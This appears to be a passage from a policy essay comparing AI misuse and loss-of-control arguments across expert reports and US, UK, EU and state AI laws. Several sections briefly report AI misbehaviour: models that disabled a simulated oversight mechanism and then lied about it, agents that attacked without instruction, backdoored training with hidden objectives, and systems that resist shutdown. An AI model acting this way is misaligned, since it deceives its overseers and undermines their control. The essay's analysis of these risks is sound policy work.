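### A more decisive experiment

A better experiment would first ask people for their views on AGI, perhaps a few weeks early so that the question didn't influence later answers. Researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would read about a small cult that uses an AI model to make a virus that kills a million people. The second would read about an AI system that has the virus made in pursuit of its own goal, with the same death toll. The third would read both texts, and the fourth would read something harmless, perhaps about music.

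If misuse arguments work because they don't need AGI, the cult scenario should be more believable than the scheming-machine scenario by a wider margin among AGI sceptics than among people who expect AGI soon. If the margin is the same in both groups, something else must explain it, such as everyone's familiarity with terrorism. Detecting a difference between the two margins takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single margin of the same size. That is feasible with the public, as Hoes and Gilardi's sample shows, but would be difficult with AI researchers.

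To test for displacement, the researchers would ask everyone to rate both risks and then divide a fixed budget between them. Ratings alone could miss displacement, because a person can give both risks nine out of ten. If readers of the cult story rated loss of control as highly as the music group did but gave it less money, the story would have changed their priorities but not their beliefs. Asking again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

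Legislators would be unlikely to sit through all this, but researchers could adapt the Schiffs' method. They could invite half the legislators to a briefing on misuse and the other half to one on loss of control, then record who came and which bills they later supported.

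## Expert reports that sort risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

People who disagreed about AI backed the same law in the June 2026 letter on DNA screening. Since 2024, people with similar disagreements have also worked together on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence commissioned by governments. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts AI-assisted bioweapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. AGI sceptics and people who fear an AI takeover can both help write such a report because they don't have to agree on which danger matters more.

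### Misuse, accidents and structure

By 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. An accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division considers only the last step before the harm.

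One of their examples is the railways of 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing European governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened country would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if neither side wanted war and no AI system took part in the fighting.

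Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended adding a *structural* perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situations in which people make decisions, and how those situations affect the technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

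How people view a risk affects which remedies they consider. Those who see misuse will try to keep AI away from malicious people and punish those who abuse it, while those who see an accident will want more careful engineers and systems that are easier to understand. But if the problem is competitive pressure, a more careful engineer may achieve little, and the remedy has to change everyone's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared looking at these pressures to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

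### Three editions of one report

Countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated its advisory panel. The OECD also nominated a panel member for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February.

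The interim panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce. But according to Bengio's announcement of the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated panel members, and the United States is not among those listed in the report. The panel's involvement is therefore poor evidence about the views of the US government, which oversees most of the leading AI companies.

The headings under each category changed considerably between the interim edition and the latest one:

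| Category | Interim edition, May 2024 | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation; cyberattacks; dangerous uses of science | Fake content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Products that don't work as expected; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
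| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global AI divide; market concentration; the environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

The January 2025 edition still covered bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. As a result, malicious use went from four of thirteen headings to four of eight, although nobody had ranked it higher. Several of the dropped headings, such as market concentration and privacy, are close to the systemic risks that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

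Loss of control got slightly more space than bioweapons in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, it took up about three pages, compared with two for dangerous uses of science. In 2026, it took up about eight, compared with seven for biological and chemical risks.

The "systemic" category also differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective. It mostly covers *effects* of widespread AI use, such as unemployment. The competitive pressure to release products quickly is much closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, but the interim edition discusses it under "cross-cutting risk factors", which can make many risks worse.

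### Two kinds of disagreement

In 2024, Bengio's interim "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI" found little sign that AI had yet made either bioweapons or loss of control a serious danger. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did, though future threats were hard to rule out. Experts broadly agreed that current systems could not escape human control, but disagreed about whether future ones might. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The report said this disagreement was hard to resolve because experts had no agreed method for estimating the probability.

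By 2026 the assessment of biological risk had changed, and several companies, including Anthropic, had added safeguards to new models as a precaution. The 2026 report still found "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI increased the overall risk. Some experts thought it was still very hard to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Experts also disagreed about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with expertise more efficient. The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger, since criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

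The *International AI Safety Report 2026* again describes some experts who find loss of control implausible and others who think it likely enough to deserve attention. It gives three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. An AGI sceptic can doubt the first condition, while Thorstad's criticisms of instrumental convergence concern the second. Somebody who trusts companies to monitor their systems and limit what those systems can access can doubt the third.

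The evidence was mixed. In one laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the attacks by AI agents in summer 2026.

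Experts disagree about bioweapons mainly because they don't know how much help today's models give, and about loss of control because they expect different things from future systems. An official who reads that both risks are "uncertain" could easily miss this difference. A larger laboratory trial could narrow the disagreement about bioweapons within a year or two, but testing today's models may do little to change minds about systems that don't exist yet.

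### Writing together without agreeing

Kapoor was in the writing group for the latest edition, and Narayanan, Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. Narayanan and Kapoor take the risk of extinction much less seriously than Hinton does, but none of them had to change his mind to take part.

The report covers general-purpose AI, which the interim edition calls "a much weaker concept" than AGI, so AGI sceptics can write about its risks without giving up their doubts. Each risk also has its own section, so contributors can help describe how criminals use AI even if they don't accept that it might escape control.

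The writers ask for very little agreement, even within a section. They warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it. They don't rank the risks or recommend policies, and they record disagreement in the text. In the interim edition, they admitted, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major."

Many contributors would drop out if the report required them to accept every heading as a serious danger. If 80% of experts accepted each of the eight headings, independently of the others, only 17% would accept all eight. The report requires them to agree only that each heading is worth describing, which far more experts would do.

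According to a disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, or even of Bengio. Kapoor supported a specific law when he signed the DNA letter, but his name in the report shows only that he was willing to work on it.

### When is it enough to agree on a list?

Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements in a 1995 law review article. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because an obscure species might provide a useful medicine. They can pass a law together without settling which reason is better. Sunstein also described the opposite, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it means in practice. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for instance, but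 they disagree about abortion.

Unlike the DNA letter, which resembles the law on endangered species, the *International AI Safety Report* is more like the agreement about murder. Its contributors accept "loss of control" as a heading but disagree about what, if anything, governments should do about it. Sunstein mainly uses "incompletely theorized agreement" to mean agreement on a particular decision, and the report avoids recommending one.

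In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They proposed that researchers focused on AI's near-term effects and those focused on its long-term dangers cooperate on selected policies that both groups had reason to want, while keeping their own views. Stix was later in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Maas was an informal reviewer, though that doesn't show that their proposal influenced the report.

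This kind of cooperation makes sense when an action is worthwhile whichever side is right. For example, testing how well AI models can hack computers is useful both to people who fear criminals and to people who fear that an AI system might resist being shut down. The interim edition lists finding software flaws and persuading people among the abilities that could increase the risk of loss of control, and refers readers to the sections on malicious use for evidence about these abilities.

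The agreement only postpones the dispute when the next decision depends on who is right about loss of control. For example, two people who wrote the same report could still disagree about whether to let AI systems help run a power grid. Keeping them out would give up some benefits, and letting them in could increase the risk of losing control. Someone who considers loss of control implausible would mainly weigh the lost benefits against the risk of ordinary errors. Someone who considers it likely might want to keep AI out even if it made fewer errors than people do.

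Rules that apply only above some level of danger raise the same problem. The 2026 edition describes it as difficult to judge when the risk of a model undermining human control is high enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Legislators still have to choose a threshold or leave the choice to a regulator.

Postponing a dispute can still be useful if better evidence is coming. Researchers can reasonably hope for such evidence on some questions about bioweapons, because they know how to run larger trials. That hope is less reasonable for loss of control, unless they first find a method both sides accept for estimating the risk.

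### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher Krueger (2023) argues that dividing existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into accidents and misuse is harmful. He considers most of this risk to be structural, like climate change. He expects that, without regulation, people will deploy AI systems recklessly because much of the harm would fall on others.

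He thinks calling the resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He worries more about ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

Several researchers replied on the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested more than "accident" did that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural risk" was often the better description. He later clarified that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, not to the words themselves.

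Steven Byrnes defended the distinction because, when explaining AI risk, he needs to separate an AGI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He finds that ordinary people tend to assume he means deliberate destruction, because they see the alternative as "weird sci-fi stuff". They may keep assuming this even after he has corrected them many times.

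This is only one researcher's impression, but it suggests another reason misuse arguments might seem so widely accepted. Some people who say they worry about an AI catastrophe may be imagining a person using AI to do harm, even when the question was about a machine with its own goals. Surveys that don't specify who or what causes the catastrophe would not reveal this.

Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are not a good pair of categories for existential risk. If two countries used AGIs to fight each other and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not call the outcome an accident, because the AGIs did what their makers wanted. But neither country would necessarily have misused them.

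The *International AI Safety Report* partly avoids Krueger's objection because it has a third category and because "malfunction" describes what the system did without suggesting that its makers were innocent. But the Uber crash still doesn't fit any of the categories well. "Misuse" is a poor fit because the engineers didn't want to hurt anyone, and so is "malfunction", because the car detected the pedestrian in time and the engineers had turned off the brake. "Systemic" is no better, since it covers harms from widespread use of AI.

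### Structure as a cause of other risks

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, think structure should be a way of examining any risk rather than a separate category. They ask which incentives make harmful choices more likely. On this view, the Uber crash is partly an accident and also has structural causes. If researchers publish a language model to gain recognition and others use it to spread misinformation, that is misuse, but the researchers' incentives helped make it possible.

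On this view, one risk can have several kinds of cause, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. Krueger's claim that the large majority is structural would have to become a claim about how much incentives contribute to each risk. That claim would be less dramatic but more useful, because it would lead people to ask how much changing incentives would help.

A terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a viral bioweapon, for example, is clearly misusing it, but the company may also have released the chatbot too early because a competitor was about to release one. Restricting terrorists' access and reducing the competitive pressure on companies are both possible remedies, but classifying the case as malicious use draws attention mainly to the first.

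Clarke and Whittlestone also describe a kind of takeover in which well-meaning companies and governments gradually give AI systems more control because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals. The systems eventually control the future, even though everyone made sensible decisions given what the others were doing.

A commenter objected that the Uber engineers had surely realised that they were making the car less safe. In reply, one of the post's authors agreed that the crash was not simply an accident, and said that it was probably less confusing to think of failures as mixtures of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives. The discussion under the post also mentions a scale that lawyers use:

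- The person wanted the harm (intent).
- They knew it would follow from what they did (oblique intent).
- They knew it might follow (recklessness).
- They should have known that it might (negligence).
- Nobody could have expected them to know (accident).

This scale includes the selfish people Krueger worries about, who would mostly be reckless or negligent. It is better for assigning blame after a disaster than for predicting one, because it depends on what people knew at the time.

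### Cases that fit two categories

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that its categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Loss of control is the clearest example of overlap. The report discusses it mostly under malfunctions, but that discussion includes the possibility that someone deliberately builds or instructs an AI system to undermine human control, which could equally count as malicious use. The report calls gradual loss of control through excessive reliance on AI "passive", and discusses similar scenarios under systemic risks, in the section on human autonomy.

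They discuss tampering under cyberattacks. An attacker might secretly interfere with a model's training so that it pursues a hidden objective once people start using it. The model would then work as the attacker intended but malfunction from the point of view of its developer and users. If it were capable and widely used, a small group might gain a great deal of covert influence. They note that nobody has established whether this is feasible in practice.

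The attacks by AI agents in 2026 raise the opposite problem. The report puts cyberattacks under malicious use, but nobody had told the agents to carry these out. Much of a company's defence against intruders is the same whether or not a person ordered the attack.

Overlap between the categories does little harm when they only determine the order of a report's chapters, but it can leave a risk unaddressed when a government gives each category to a different department. Biosecurity officials might assume that AI specialists are handling the risk of an AI system making a virus on its own initiative, while the AI specialists assume that biosecurity officials handle anything involving viruses.

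### Sorting by who, why and when

In 2024, researchers at MIT FutureTech and their collaborators released the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from dozens of earlier classifications. Some of them later ran the survey of 272 experts described above. The repository sorts risks by subject, such as misinformation, and by cause. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment.

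Here is one way to classify four cases under both schemes:

| Case | *International AI Safety Report* | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a chatbot to make a virus | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| A deployed AI system hides its aims and resists shutdown | Malfunction | AI, intentional, after deployment |
| A chatbot gives a patient misleading advice | Malfunction | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
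| Engineers disable an emergency brake to impress their boss | No obvious category | Human, unintentional, timing debatable |

The MIT classification puts a scheming AI and an unreliable chatbot in different categories, while the *International AI Safety Report* counts both as malfunctions. The MIT classification also has a category for what the Uber engineers did, but it doesn't separate recklessness from bad luck, because it treats both as unintentional.

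But this precision could make agreement harder. Classifying the scheming machine requires saying that an AI system can cause harm intentionally, and someone who thinks that AI systems have no goals will object. The word "malfunction" allows that person and a believer in the takeover argument to write about the same behaviour without discussing whether the machine intended it. The 2026 edition similarly defines deception and other abilities relevant to loss of control purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system has experiences.

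The repository doesn't rank risks either. Readers can count how many earlier classifications include a risk, but the count measures how often people have written about it, not how likely it is.

### Agreement on what to study

The expert reports have produced the most agreement on research. The *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026 lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its research priorities, along with testing AI systems and predicting their wider effects. People who find loss of control implausible can support research on it, since the results might prove them right.

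The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists gaps in the evidence for each risk. For bioweapons, researchers need to find out how a model's test scores relate to the actual danger. For loss of control, they need more detailed accounts of how it could happen, and better evidence on whether worrying behaviour seen in laboratories would become dangerous in more capable systems.

Bengio's team chose to focus the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October 2025, on the areas that had changed most since January. Its foreword mentions biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. Rapid change is a good reason to update a report, but this emphasis doesn't show which risks are largest, because a small risk can also change quickly.

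Governments can also accept all three categories without paying much attention to loss of control, the most disputed risk. The Australian government's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one example of real-world harm for each category, with cyberattacks for misuse, misleading advice for malfunctions and effects on jobs for systemic risk. It doesn't include loss of control, which is understandable in a list of harms that are already happening. But governments that accept "malfunctions" as a category may be agreeing only that chatbots are unreliable.

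The reports are weak evidence that misuse arguments have persuaded AGI sceptics, because contributing to a report doesn't mean accepting every argument in it. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to a report with a section on loss of control, but their published essays show that they still consider that risk far more speculative. Their contributions therefore don't show that they accept the report's argument about bioweapons either.

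## Laws, official mandates and bills since 2023

Official texts about catastrophic AI risk mention misuse more often than loss of control, as expected if misuse arguments have a political advantage. Such an advantage should also lead governments to require more of AI companies because of misuse, but the texts that cover only misuse have required almost nothing of them, and the laws that bind them also cover loss of control. These laws are better evidence of what a government took seriously than expert reports are, because a law has to specify the harms it covers and what somebody must do, while contributors to a report can list loss of control without asking anybody to act on it.

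### Amodei's testimony

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and similar problems had already arrived. Within two or three years, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Later, autonomous systems might become hard to control and, at worst, threaten all of humanity.

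Amodei wanted the senators to focus on the next two or three years. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to see whether AI could supply the steps in making a bioweapon that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Models could already supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would soon supply all of them unless developers added safeguards. He gave few details in public but offered the senators a private briefing.

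He wrote that he put misuse first because long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" and, although he thought they could be real, were so abstract and distant that it was hard to make policy about them. He suggested that it might be best to approach them indirectly, by working on nearer risks as practice. He proposed compulsory safety tests for new models, with the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials as the top priority. The same tests could measure whether a model could escape human control, so a senator could have supported them only because of bioweapons and still have helped fund research on loss of control.

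The senators seem to have responded as he hoped. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described concern among both Democrats and Republicans. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who testified beside Amodei, are better known for warning about loss of control, so the senators could have focused on that risk instead. But one news report is weak evidence of what moved them, and expressing alarm at a hearing did not commit them to voting for legislation.

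The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards as a precaution, but Hong's laboratory trial had found no clear benefit to novices. Amodei had forecast a risk, not a certainty, so the trial doesn't refute him, but it gives his forecast little support.

### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, widely applicable AI model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to be good at them. The definition gives three examples of such risks:

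- The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The example about non-experts is nearly the same as the misuse uplift argument. The example about evading control covers at least part of the takeover argument. People could apply it without believing in AGI because the test was what a model could do.

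The rest of the order gave misuse much more attention. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies report their safety tests to the government. Until officials had written guidance on testing, companies had to include any results about bioweapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Of these, only self-replication mainly concerned loss of control.

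Worries about biology also influenced the thresholds. For most models, reporting was required only if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Models built to act on their own were not given a lower threshold than most models.

The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to investigate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity, and the White House science office to set up screening of DNA orders. It gave no agency a comparable job on AI systems that escape control. But the order also dealt with jobs, civil rights, privacy, competition and immigration, so Biden might well have signed something similar if nobody had mentioned bioweapons.

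Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed a declaration that warned of both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Governments were evidently willing to name loss of control in 2023, though this was easier because they were promising little more than to study the risks and keep talking.

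### American proposals limited to misuse

In April 2024 four senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, proposed a much stricter plan. The plan, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would have required companies to notify a regulator before training any of the most advanced models and to get a licence before releasing one.

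Under the framework proposed by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, the regulator would have considered only whether a model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. A model that deceived its own developers could in principle have got a licence if those safeguards were sound. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to this gap and asked the senators to add the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could lead to catastrophe even when the people using them meant well. The framework left a little room for this concern, since the regulator would also have had to report to Congress on new risks.

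In the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Romney said the framework's aim was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI". The framework, which never became law, is a clear example of officials using the misuse argument to justify strict rules for AI companies.

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, followed by a second draft in January 2025. The voluntary guidance advised developers on how to anticipate, measure and reduce deliberate misuse. The executive order NIST was working under named both misuse and loss of control, and an agency can address one risk at a time, so the guidance's focus on misuse doesn't show that NIST dismissed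 loss of control.

### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, ending compulsory reports on tests for both bioweapons and self-replication. If the misuse argument had convinced officials of both parties that companies must report such tests, one might have expected at least the bioweapons requirement to survive.

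Federal concern about AI misuse outlasted the obligation. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mandate to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" makes more sense here if it means that officials know how to test for a risk than if it means they can show the risk to a doubter, which would be an official endorsement of premise economy. Nobody had demonstrated that AI gave novices much help with bioweapons, and less than two weeks earlier Anthropic had said only that it could no longer rule this out.

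Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute in February. The announcement named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes Britain as following the American lead, but Britain changed the name first. British ministers may still have been responding to the new mood in Washington. The institute has continued to study loss of control under its new name.

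The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 made testing for weapons and cyber risks a federal priority. It also proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, largely because the armed forces and other security agencies need systems they can rely on. The plan did not present AI systems escaping human control as a danger to the public.

By June 2026 the scope had narrowed further. Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a category of "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using secret tests of their cyber capabilities. A model would not qualify for its virology capabilities if it was poor at hacking. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other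 trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described it as part of a shift from AI *safety*, such as giving systems human values, to AI *security*, such as protecting them from attack. The shift was incomplete, since three days after the order Trump told national-security agencies to adopt only AI systems that were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

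The administration has gone further than the voluntary 30-day review in its own order at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This was apparently the ban on Claude Fable that the government later lifted. Misuse seems to have been the main worry, given the model's hacking ability. The decision covered only one company's product and set no general rule for later models.

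### Which texts name loss of control?

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Compulsory reporting; revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Political statement |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework, April 2024 | Yes | No | Proposal; never became law |
| NIST draft guidance on misuse, July 2024 | Yes | No | Voluntary |
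| UK AI Security Institute announcement, February 2025 | Yes | No, though research continued | No power over companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mandate, June 2025 | Yes | No | Voluntary testing |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Only as a research topic | Government plan |
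| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber only | No | Voluntary |

All eleven texts in the table mention misuse, and five clearly mention loss of control. But none of the texts that leave out loss of control has ever required AI developers to do anything. The two state laws and the EU code mention both risks.

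California's SB 53 is the most explicit. It covers the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In such an incident, a model might give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evade the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. New York's law, as amended in 2026, is similar.

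*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the EU code's four main risks as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code may name these risks partly because the European Commission had independent experts, including Bengio, chair the drafting. By contrast, the American mandate of 2025 came from the Commerce Department, under an administration that wanted to remove burdens on AI companies.

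Such an administration has reason to prefer both narrow rules and voluntary ones, so the table doesn't show that leaving out loss of control makes a measure weak. But it is evidence against the idea that legislators will act on AI catastrophe only if advocates avoid mentioning loss of control.

Whether an AI bill becomes law may depend more on how much it requires of companies than on which risks it covers. SB 53, which became law, covers loss of control, but it mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so including that risk adds little to their burden. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also covered harm from models acting with little human oversight, but its requirements were heavier, and the governor vetoed it. The four senators' framework left out loss of control but would have required licences, and it was never enacted. Three cases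 from two legislatures can't settle the question.

### What else could explain the focus on misuse?

American officials often gave misuse as their reason. There is no need to doubt their sincerity, but other causes would have led them to similar policies.

One reason misuse concerns led to policy is that governments already have laws and offices for dealing with weapons and crime. An official worried about AI and nerve agents can consult people who have spent their careers on nerve agents. Biden's order gave much of its work to such people at the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense. The four senators suggested the Department of Energy as a possible regulator partly because it already handles restricted nuclear data. Trump's 2026 order told the Attorney General to give priority to existing hacking and fraud laws when criminals use AI, so it didn't need to create a new crime.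 By contrast, no government department had decades of experience with AI systems that resist shutdown.

The agencies in charge also influence which kind of misuse gets attention. Bioweapons have been the misuse argument's main example since at least Amodei's testimony, but the definition in the 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities. By then, state-linked hackers had used AI in real attacks, and the order gave the main decision to the NSA, which specializes in codes and computer networks. The attacks and the NSA's expertise explain the focus on cyber capabilities better than the general misuse argument does, since that argument should have made bioweapons prominent in the order too.

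Rivalry with China is another influence. It makes misuse by foreign adversaries a natural concern for senators, but it also makes them reluctant to slow American companies down. The four senators wanted to protect the country from extreme risks while helping its AI industry "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". A government with both aims will tend to prefer testing for weapons capabilities over restricting what companies may build. This may explain why misuse stayed on the agenda after 2025 but mandatory requirements did not.

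Lobbying has affected how much the rules require of companies. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to covered models. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30. The dispute was over the length of a voluntary review, so these officials could object to the delay and still accept that models might help hackers. Lobbying can also favor stricter rules, as when Amodei asked Congress in 2023 for compulsory tests that his own company would have had to pass.

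### DNA screening before and after the AI argument

Screening of DNA orders is a good test of whether worries about AI affected policy, because governments had reasons for it long before chatbots. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups then developed screening software and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. If worries about AI made a difference, official activity should have increased or changed once they spread.

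Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. These include reports, letters and bills as well as rules. Three of the 18 came in September and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, though one was a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo about biosecurity risks from AI. Only four of the 18 mention AI in their titles. Two proposals for screening laws reached Congress the week before Amodei testified, so his testimony can't have caused them.

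Mehta and Hopkins attribute the increase partly to AI-enabled bioweapons, but also to covid, American intelligence reports about foreign bioweapons programmes, and DNA suppliers' unusual willingness to accept regulation. In 2026, federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals, which led to further calls for biosecurity measures. With so many causes, a count of official documents can't show how much AI contributed.

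In April 2024, ten members of Congress, five from each party, wrote to the White House urging it to carry out the screening part of Biden's AI order. Six of them gave reasons in a press release from Congresswoman Julia Brownley's office, and four of those six mentioned AI. One of the four, Republican Rich McCormick, wanted to stop malicious people "using artificial intelligence to endanger our daily lives". The other two, Brownley and Senator Ed Markey, spoke only about biotechnology. The letter conceded that making a pathogen from scratch was "still not straightforward in practice".

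Members of both parties therefore cited AI misuse as a reason. The letter doesn't show that the misuse argument changed their minds, since Markey had already sponsored a screening bill and none of them said what they thought about AGI.

Later that month the White House published a screening framework. From April 2025, federally funded life-science researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders of 200 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that a stricter stage, starting in October 2026, would lower the threshold to 50 and require suppliers to look for dangerous sequences, even those not from a listed pathogen.

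The DNA screening framework came from Biden's AI order, so its status was in doubt after Trump revoked that order. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, which told officials to replace the framework within 90 days with one that was easier to enforce. The order was mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious. DNA screening survived because it no longer depended on a policy about AI, and people who feared careless virologists could support it for their own reasons.

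The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research showed the same mixture of motives. Nextgov covered it under the headline *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, gave three principles for the policy: banning research that is too risky, monitoring the rest, and holding scientists and their funders accountable.

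### The policy of November 2026

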